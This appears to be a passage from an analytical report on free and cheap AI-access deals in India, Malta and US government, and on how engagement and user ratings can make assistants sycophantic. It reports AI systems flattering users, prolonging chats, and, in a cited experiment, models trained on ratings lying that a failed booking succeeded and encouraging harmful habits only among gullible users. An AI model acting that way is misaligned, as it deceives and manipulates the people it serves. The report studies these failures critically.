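Perplexity's offer to Airtel customers was the first of the big Indian giveaways to end. New activations closed on 16 January 2026, but everyone who had joined kept twelve months of access, so the first free years ended in July 2026 and the last will end in January 2027. The best evidence so far comes from Sensor Tower and Appfigures, which estimate app use and revenue. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports their figures.

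The giveaway created lasting use. Perplexity averaged about 2.6 million monthly users in India in the first half of 2025. It peaked at 22 million in October and still had around 14 million in July 2026, although downloads had fallen by more than 90 per cent once the offer closed to new users.

Perplexity's net mobile revenue in India also rose, from $70,000 in December 2025 to $156,000 in July 2026, according to Appfigures. The July figure is equivalent to about 9,000 subscriptions at the usual price of $200 a year, or about $17 a month. Most of the 14 million users still had free months left, so this doesn't show what share of them will pay once the free period ends.

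The first expiries are more informative. From 18 July to 12 August, average daily revenue from in-app purchases was 9 per cent higher than in the previous 30 days. The app had 5.9 million Indian downloads in July 2025, most presumably prompted by the offer. If 1 per cent of those had led to a $17 monthly subscription through the app a year later, monthly revenue would have risen by about $1 million, roughly six times the July total. Either very few people converted, or most of those who converted pay Perplexity directly, outside the app stores. If very few converted, *ρ* is tiny in India at that price, and no amount of stickiness could have added half a point in those weeks.

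Some of those who did pay may not have meant to. As Begeek points out, the free subscriptions renewed automatically, and Sensor Tower can't separate people who chose to stay from people who forgot to cancel. *From 'free for a year' to card-on-file* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the anger among Airtel customers in January, when Perplexity began requiring a payment card during what they had understood to be a free year. Keeping a card on file can turn more free users into paying ones without any change in how the assistant talks. It can even reverse the incentive to increase use, because the most profitable subscriber is one who forgets the subscription and keeps paying without using it.

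According to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), the first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, and renewals at ₹399 a month began. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many subscribers stayed, and one month of renewals would be weak evidence anyway.

OpenAI seems to have offered a lower price to some subscribers who tried to cancel. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, passes on reports of an offer of ₹99 a month for three months. The offer reportedly appeared after a cancellation survey, and the advice being shared was to give price as the reason for leaving and Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI hasn't explained whether this is a deliberate retention tactic, a test or a regional promotion.

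The discount lowers *V* in the formula for the people who are undecided. Three months at ₹99 instead of ₹399 cost OpenAI ₹900, or roughly $10. If that reduces a converted user's value from $30 to $20, the 120 extra messages in the example bring in only ten cents, which no longer covers their computing cost even at $0.001 each. A discount is also more precise than flattery because it reaches only people who are about to leave, while a more flattering model changes the product for everyone, including people who dislike flattery.

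Price clearly influences Indian users. When OpenAI introduced Go as a cheap paid plan in August 2025, the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers in India more than doubled within a month, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI's big bet on India* (2025). At that point, users had not yet had a free year in which to form a habit.

We don't yet know how many Jio customers will start paying Google when their free 18-month subscriptions end, because the first of these won't expire until spring 2027.

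### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising came to India in the last week of August 2026, when the earliest users of the free Go year had a little over two months left. For those users, *a* rose from zero to a positive value partway through the deal. Gupta reports that more than 50 brands were due to start in the first week, and that businesses could then book campaigns from ₹725 a day. *a* did not change for Malta or for the American agencies, whose plans carry no advertising.

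OpenAI's total gives a rough idea of how large *a* might be. An annual rate of $3 billion, spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, is $2.50 per person per year. For someone who sends three or four messages a day, that is about $0.002 a message, the figure in the example. The true figure for an Indian user is probably lower, because advertisers generally pay less to reach people with less to spend.

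The options OpenAI gives its users show that it treats free messages without advertising as a cost to limit. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that when OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, users on the Free tier could turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

Advertisers don't pay for every kind of conversation, though. Ji and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that in most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. A question about which washing machine to buy can lead to such a payment. Reassurance about a break-up probably doesn't, and OpenAI keeps advertisements away from health and mental health. In the conversations where flattery could do the most harm, one more message often brings in no direct revenue but still costs money to compute. This weakens the incentive to prolong them but doesn't remove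 it, because a person who comes for reassurance may later ask about washing machines.

Advertising also changes what OpenAI loses when a free year ends. Before August, an Indian user who declined to pay ₹399 went back to the Free tier and cost OpenAI money without bringing any in. Now she sees advertisements there, so OpenAI has less reason than before to convert her to a paid plan and more reason to keep her on ChatGPT.

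### A model of advertising and subscriptions

The formula treats each payment scheme as given. Ji and colleagues ask which combination of plans a developer would choose if it could set everything at once. In their model, published in October 2026, a single company with no competitors offers a menu of plans. Each plan has a response quality *q*, an advertising intensity *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Users differ in how much they value quality, measured by *θ*, which runs evenly from 0 to 1. A user's benefit is

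*θq*(1 − *δα*) − *T*

so advertising removes a share of the quality, up to *δ*, for instance because users trust sponsored advice less or hold back private details. Better quality costs the company more to supply. It also makes each advertisement more valuable, because an assistant that understands what someone wants can match the advertisement to it.

The company can't see how much a particular user values quality, so it has to keep those who value it highly from choosing the cheap plan. A pure subscription business does this by giving nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. Advertising makes it worthwhile to serve even users who won't pay.

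In one case they plot, advertising can destroy up to 60 per cent of quality. Their formulas show that the 25 per cent of users who care least about quality still get nothing useful. The next 42 per cent get a useful service with the maximum advertising, 18 per cent get a plan with some advertising, and the top 15 per cent get a plan without any. Compared with pure subscription, the 42 per cent gain and everyone above them loses. The best plan has the same quality as before but costs about 5 per cent more, because the plan below it is now worse and so fewer people are tempted to downgrade.

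Limits on advertising can help users, up to a point. In a harsher case, where advertising can reduce quality by 90 per cent, a cap at 78 per cent of the maximum gives users a total benefit of 0.049 on the model's scale, compared with 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. The ban does worse than the cap because it removes the money that pays for the cheap plans. Ji and colleagues also find that when computing becomes cheaper, the company offers better answers with fewer advertisements, and its advertising revenue can still rise.

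Ji and colleagues assume the link between quality and advertising revenue that gives the company a reason to improve its answers, and they acknowledge that the industry practices behind this assumption don't prove it. In their model, the company also doesn't choose how many messages people send, and users judge the quality of a plan correctly, so it could gain nothing by flattering them. The model can therefore help explain who gets a good assistant and what they pay for it, but not whether advertising makes the assistant ingratiating.

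Experiments suggest that real users move between plans in roughly this way. In four studies with 1,063 participants, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found that adding one plan with advertising led free users to move up to it but also led paying subscribers to move down. Offering two such plans kept more subscribers on their existing plans while still attracting free users. OpenAI now has two plans with advertising, Free and Go. Participants were choosing plans in an experiment rather than spending their own money every month, so the size of the effect in India is unknown.

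### From a dollar per agency to a price per token

The American contracts were closer to free trials, although they looked like flat fees with no reward for extra use. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said he expected suppliers to base their renewal prices on how much agencies had used the tools during the promotion (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers*). If he was right, each message sent during the one-dollar year cost the developer money but strengthened its case for a larger payment afterwards, so *V* in the formula rises with *m*.

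Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned in a March 2026 paper that agencies were losing their bargaining power. She argued that months of working habits would keep agencies from switching products even where they technically could, and wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." In May, a GSA official counted more than 120 orders under the programme, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools.

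The first renewal went better for the buyers than this suggests. Since 1 October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the token, at half the usual price, under GSA's 27-month agreement, which has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user and extended eligibility to about 23 million people across all levels of government, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Still, agencies that paid a dollar for a year now have a bill with no fixed limit, and the value of the discount depends on the full price.

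The other two contracts due to expire in September were for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page that the agency updated on 25 November, lists Claude at 40 per cent off token prices until January 2029. Gemini is still $0.47 per agency, now until February 2027. Google's reseller says customers must renew at a price per user after that. Google would then gain from having more employees on the system, but lose a little on each additional message they sent.

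Consumption pricing gives a developer the most direct reason to prolong a conversation, as long as the price after any discount still exceeds the cost. Because the charge is for text, it rewards long answers as well as frequent ones. It may also reward long conversations more than proportionally, because a model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, the model processes 1,500 tokens over two exchanges and 27,500 over ten, which is about 18 times as much text for five times as many exchanges. Developers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which reduces the effect. Under a flat fee, long conversations work against the developer, because it bears the cost of the rereading.

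The buyer's incentive changes too. During the dollar year, an agency had no financial reason to care if an assistant padded its answers. Now padding raises the bill, and GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. With no minimum order, an agency that sees rising costs and no better work can cut its spending at once. For such a buyer *ρ*′ may be negative, with each wasted message making renewal less likely. But a consumption report shows how much text an office paid for, and a manager who sees that amount double can't easily tell whether people found a good use for the assistant or it started padding its answers.

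### Scale and training data

Even a deal with a strong incentive may be too small to affect how a developer builds its model. If all 32,000 people who had finished Malta's course by November chose ChatGPT, they would be about one in 37,500 of its weekly users. The gain of $0.15 per user from the example would be worth $4,800 a year in Malta. If the same change annoyed people elsewhere enough to cost OpenAI a hundredth of a cent per user, it would lose $120,000. Even the roughly one million US government employees who already use ChatGPT are less than 0.1% of its weekly users.

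India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Gupta, or around a tenth of the worldwide total at the time, though how many of them took the free year is unknown. With that many users, a change that increased revenue there would matter in any company-wide decision. Developers can also give one model different instructions for different products or countries, which costs far less than training a separate model, so a deal's small size doesn't entirely protect its users from such changes.

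Whether a company can train its next model on users' conversations depends on the product tier. The data policy OpenAI published in 2025 allowed it to train on conversations from personal plans, such as Free and Plus, unless the user opted out. By default, it did not train on Enterprise or Education conversations. Google made a similar distinction between personal Gemini accounts and its products for organisations. Under these general rules, companies can train on conversations from Maltese residents on Plus and Indians on Go, but normally not on those from federal employees. Malta's agreement is unpublished and may contain different terms. The new federal agreement includes GSA's own conditions for safeguarding government data.

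Even when users on personal plans had opted out of training, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on a whole conversation if they rated an answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

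## What happened when user approval entered training

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give OpenAI conversations to train on and a score for each rated answer. In April 2025 the company used those scores as an extra reward signal for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began withdrawing the new version three days after it reached all users because it flattered people. The company explained what happened in two posts, and its employees later told reporters more.

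### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, OpenAI starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

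The April update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not disclose how it weighted the signals or what the primary signal consisted of.

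Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a model flatter users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks about her poem and the model can write an honest critique or a flattering one. The honest critique scores 0.70 on the primary signal and 0.50 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.80. If the developer lets ratings make up 20 per cent of the total score, the honest critique still leads, 0.66 to 0.64. If a better memory also helps the model tailor its compliments, and this lifts the flattering critique's user rating to 0.95, the flattering critique leads, 0.67 to 0.66. With better memory alone, the honest critique would still lead, because ratings would not count towards the score.

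| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| Better memory only | 0.70 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| User ratings only | 0.66 | 0.64 | Honesty |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.67 | Flattery |

A developer that tested the two changes separately would approve both. OpenAI said memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

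Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, users' choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

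OpenAI therefore had to weigh good figures against the impressions of a few testers. It relied on the figures, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, believes the change removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed this. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

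OpenAI promised a good deal afterwards. In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and let people choose between personalities. In the May post it added that:

- problems of behaviour, including personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good
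- sycophancy tests would become part of the release process
- some updates would go first to volunteers
- each announcement would explain the update's known limitations.

It didn't promise to stop training on ratings or explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. One obvious measure is how many users come back, but the flattering version seems to have done well on that too.

### What employees told the New York Times

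Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidates for the April update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

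Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the release. Its members thought the model went too far to prolong conversations and gave extravagant praise, and they opened a Slack channel to discuss this. OpenAI said the testers had a vague sense that something was off, but the newspaper reported that they had already identified both problems and that the company overrode a fairly specific warning.

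The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blamed several changes. The newspaper reports that the teams who examined HH afterwards found a single cause, which was that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The rollback reduced the sycophancy but did not eliminate it. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, and described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The worst version was therefore gone after a few days, but the less sycophantic version that replaced it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

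The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

Employees quoted in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation describe OpenAI training on what users liked, then choosing between finished candidate models partly by how often people came back. None of them describes return rates as a reward signal in training, or a colleague who tried to make the chatbot flattering. The Decoder's summary goes further than these accounts in saying that OpenAI tuned the chatbot specifically to increase interaction, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries do write that the company "turned a dial" and usage went up.

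Even the narrower version is close to what sceptics of free access fear from A/B tests, but it doesn't clearly confirm that fear. HH had also beaten most other candidates on tests of intelligence, so some users may have come back because it was better at subjects like physics. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the difference in return rates.

### GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. By then it had a test for sycophancy, and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users. OpenAI had largely kept its promises from May, but a vocal group of users was furious.

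Users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. According to Platformer, within a week the company had also raised usage limits for its reasoning models and acknowledged that some people had formed powerful emotional attachments to its older models. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, get similar reactions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users of these apps responded to a personality update with grief.

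Some people who wanted GPT-4o back had reasons other than flattery. In the January 2026 post announcing the model's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed time to move their creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". An assistant can be warm and still point out flaws in someone's work. But if people judge warmth and flattery together, users may feel that something is missing when a developer removes the flattery, and the developer may be tempted to restore some of it along with the warmth.

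Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all OpenAI employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That same month, Altman said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems.

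OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was still several hundred thousand people, all of whom had to pick the old model deliberately. This small, attached group also influenced the assistant that everyone else was using. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with a reworked personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

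OpenAI let Business, Enterprise and Edu customers keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. An American agency on the one-dollar contract could therefore have kept the model for seven weeks after consumers lost it. OpenAI probably allowed this because offices build tools on a particular model and need time to test a replacement.

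### Smaller corrections since

OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner every few weeks. Its *Model Release Notes* include another withdrawal in June 2025, when the company pulled a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected more content flags. OpenAI did not mention flattery.

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on 10 February it made the same model's tone more measured. GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March with fewer caveats, and OpenAI said the model's tone directly reflected user feedback. On 16 March, the company cut back on what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…".

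Teasers encourage users to keep chatting, and they became common enough in an OpenAI product with more than a billion users that the company stepped in. OpenAI hasn't said what caused them. Training on a signal that rewards further messages could have produced them, but so could raters who see an offer of more help as good service.

Users don't always prefer longer answers, either. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spends thinking, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers shorter, with fewer bullet points. Both changes presumably also saved computing, so OpenAI could please users and cut costs at the same time.

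### The call for more user signals

OpenAI continued to use feedback from users in training after the GPT-4o affair. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which of several models answers a question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The router picks the model but doesn't write the answer, so training it on user approval can do less damage than training GPT-4o on approval did in April.

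The "code red" memo of December 2025, which delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, may have gone further. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo, and Tangermann relays the newspaper's reporting in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for one of two answers to the same question.

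Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was turning to user feedback to boost engagement, even if that meant more sycophancy, but Altman did not say this himself. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday lists the memo's aims as speed, reliability and personalisation, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference that the aim was to improve the models faster in a few areas. User feedback can also reveal errors. If thousands of people give a thumbs-down to the same wrong answer about train tickets, OpenAI should want to train on that. Still, seven months after a reward signal based on ratings had gone wrong, Altman was asking for more use of user feedback, and he gave competition as the reason.

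### An experiment with simulated users

The April update changed several things at once, and only OpenAI could test their effects separately. An older experiment isolates the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model. Most of the training began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

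Williams and colleagues ran a training procedure in four settings that mimics what a developer could do with a live product. The model talks to many users, who mark especially good and especially bad conversations. Training then makes conversations like the good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely, and the retrained model goes back for another round.

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings to a model that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
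- When users asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error.
- When users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When they asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.

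At the start, the model behaved well except in some conversations about trying something harmful. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so in a further test of the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. The trained model encouraged the gameable users' bad habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

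Training can teach a model to give harmful encouragement even if only 2 per cent of users are gameable. Suppose this encouragement earns one point from a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging them all, so it gives good advice. A model that can tell users apart gains an average of 0.02 points by encouraging only the gameable ones. The gain would still be positive if 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent of users were gameable, so the model could still learn the behaviour if training had enough examples.

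A model can learn to treat a small group differently without anyone deciding that it should, which qualifies the argument that Malta is too small to affect how OpenAI builds its models. The group has to rate answers differently from other people and be recognizable from its conversations. Nobody has shown that Maltese residents or Indian phone customers do both as a group. People who are lonely, credulous or new to the technology might, and a free offer to a whole population will reach more of them than a $20 subscription does.

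Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the failed booking and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter didn't catch. Many of the changes in behavior barely showed up on standard sycophancy tests.

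No real person took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues concede that their scenario about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The models are tiny by present standards. Even with safety data mixed in, the training depended far more on simulated ratings than a commercial developer's would, and it continued until the ratings stopped improving. OpenAI used real ratings as one signal among several, and the result was much milder. The experiment shows where training on approval can lead if nothing else limits it, but provides little evidence of how far a company would let it go.

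### At which stage sycophancy appears

Many researchers have blamed approval for sycophancy in general. They point to preference training, a late stage of development in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in November.

They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then go through one more stage that rewards answers a program can check.

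Yang and colleagues gave every copy three tests. In the first, a user asks a mathematical or medical question and, if the model answers correctly, objects more and more insistently. The score is how often the model drops its correct answer. In the second, a user describes her background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it picks hers. The third uses one-sided statements and requests for personal advice, and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

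| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
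| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was about a quarter of a point. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 shared the user's opinion, came from the last stage, where the reward depends on checkable answers and not on anyone's approval.

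To find out where the tendency comes from, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning examples evoked it about as strongly as preference examples did, but were 7 to 43 times as numerous. The datasets that evoked it most were fine-tuning sets, often written around invented characters and full of words like "glad" and "fun".

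*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), published a month earlier, supports the same conclusion. In OLMo 3, one measure of yielding to the user rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers began mixing instructions and answers into the training text, well before preference training. Another small model, K2-Horizon, already gave in to users at the earliest point measured. Later training made the ordinary version of OLMo 3 modestly less likely to give in and the reasoning version modestly more likely.

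Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. Much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers written by larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have learned by imitation what the large ones learned from human approval. As a partial check, they scored a set of human preference data, and it evoked the pattern less than either kind of training data did. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the big companies can run the full test on the models that matter most.

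### Why both results can hold

Yang and colleagues trained their models once, on a fixed collection of comparisons rather than on users' ratings. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the ratings come from the person in the conversation, the model can see what sort of person that is, and the cycle of rating and training repeats. A model can learn to agree with users from example answers and still learn to do so much more through this repeated training. The political setting is consistent with this, since the model often agreed with users at the start and did so more often after training.

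The two studies also agree that the comparisons favoured sycophancy, as the usual explanation has it. In all three model families, the answers that raters preferred evoked the pattern for agreement more strongly than the answers they rejected. But the comparisons were too few or too mild to change the models much.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues want developers to clean up the example answers used at the start of training, but Williams and colleagues found that good data did little as long as the reward still favoured bad behaviour. A developer that cleaned its examples and then trained heavily on ratings could end up with the same bad behaviour.

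According to OpenAI, the April update included fresher data as well as the new signal. If example answers can make a model sycophantic, as the November result suggests, the fresher data may have contributed to the problem. The New York Times report firmly attributes it to the exchanges users liked. To measure how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with one change left out each time and publish the results.

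The effect of access deals depends largely on whether ratings or example answers are the larger source, because new users can add ratings but can't change the example answers a developer has already collected. If a developer trains heavily on ratings, the people it gives the product to help train the model. This applies to Maltese residents on Plus and Indians on Go, but normally not to federal employees.

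### Engagement pressure without access deals

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that pressure for approval and use can change how an assistant treats people. OpenAI had a written policy against sycophancy and staff who recognised it, but still released a version that users liked and came back to. This could happen without anyone wanting a flattering assistant, as long as the company trusted the figures more than its testers.

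The episode also suggests that the pressure has limits. Users whose approval had helped produce HH, or at least the loudest of them, ridiculed it within hours, and OpenAI abandoned it within a weekend. But a civil servant who finds her agency's assistant fawning is more likely to complain to the IT department than on X, so the developer may hear about it later or not at all.

None of this is evidence about access deals themselves. HH came out almost three months before Airtel gave away its first Perplexity subscription, and more than a year before Malta's scheme. OpenAI tested HH on ordinary ChatGPT users and then released it to all of them. The employees who described the decision talked about return rates, ratings and test scores, and did not mention any government or phone company. A sceptic can fairly argue that a deal that makes return rates more valuable would add to the same pressure,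 but that is an argument by analogy.

The later memos don't show a link to the free-access deals either, although several deals were running by then. Turley and Altman wrote about competition, above all from Google. Influence could even run the other way, from user targets to giveaways. Turley set his target for daily users in October 2025, and on 4 November OpenAI began giving away a year of ChatGPT Go in India. No public document connects the two, but a giveaway and a more ingratiating model are both ways to get more daily users. A company that can give away subscriptions has less need to flatter its existing users, at least until the free year ends and it has to persuade the new users to stay.

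## Whether people come back for flattery

When a free year ends, flattery helps the developer only if it has made people more likely to stay. OpenAI employees said that users returned more often to the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025, but users may have returned because that version was more capable. Experimenters can vary only the flattery, but most have asked people whether they would come back instead of checking whether they did.

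### What people say after an assistant takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. One version took the participant's side about as readily as commercial assistants do, and the other expressed disapproval of what the participant had done.

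People who got the supportive version rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 0.6 of a point higher on a seven-point scale, a rise of about 13 per cent in the average score. This doesn't mean that 13 per cent more people would return. Across the experiments, participants also rated supportive answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and 6 to 9 per cent higher for trust.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Readers of a Reddit forum had already voted that the person in each dispute was in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, which had no significant effect on the wish to return. Approval made people want to return in this experiment, though some subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back said they missed its warmth. In the other experiment, which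 was not in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. Participants were more willing to return if they had been told this, and supportive replies raised the wish to return by almost a full point.

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but this claim goes further than their data. They measured whether people intended to come back after one encounter, and nobody had the chance to do so.

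In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults each described a personal situation and had three short chats about it, with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of the same model. The versions were unlabelled and came in random order. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic version. The other 45 per cent preferred one that didn't take their side, and the paper's test statistic implies that those two versions got about 25 and 20 per cent.

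People who picked it were more likely than those who picked either of the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Again, they made a single choice at the end of a paid session.

The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI. The rest held twelve conversations with one of the three versions, on matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to people close to them. The gap between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations).

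This trial comes closer to measuring whether people come back, because participants could quit. About 16 per cent of those talking to an AI didn't finish all twelve sessions, and the share did not differ significantly between the versions. But Ibrahim and colleagues paid people for their time and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing, so even a bored participant had a reason to return.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

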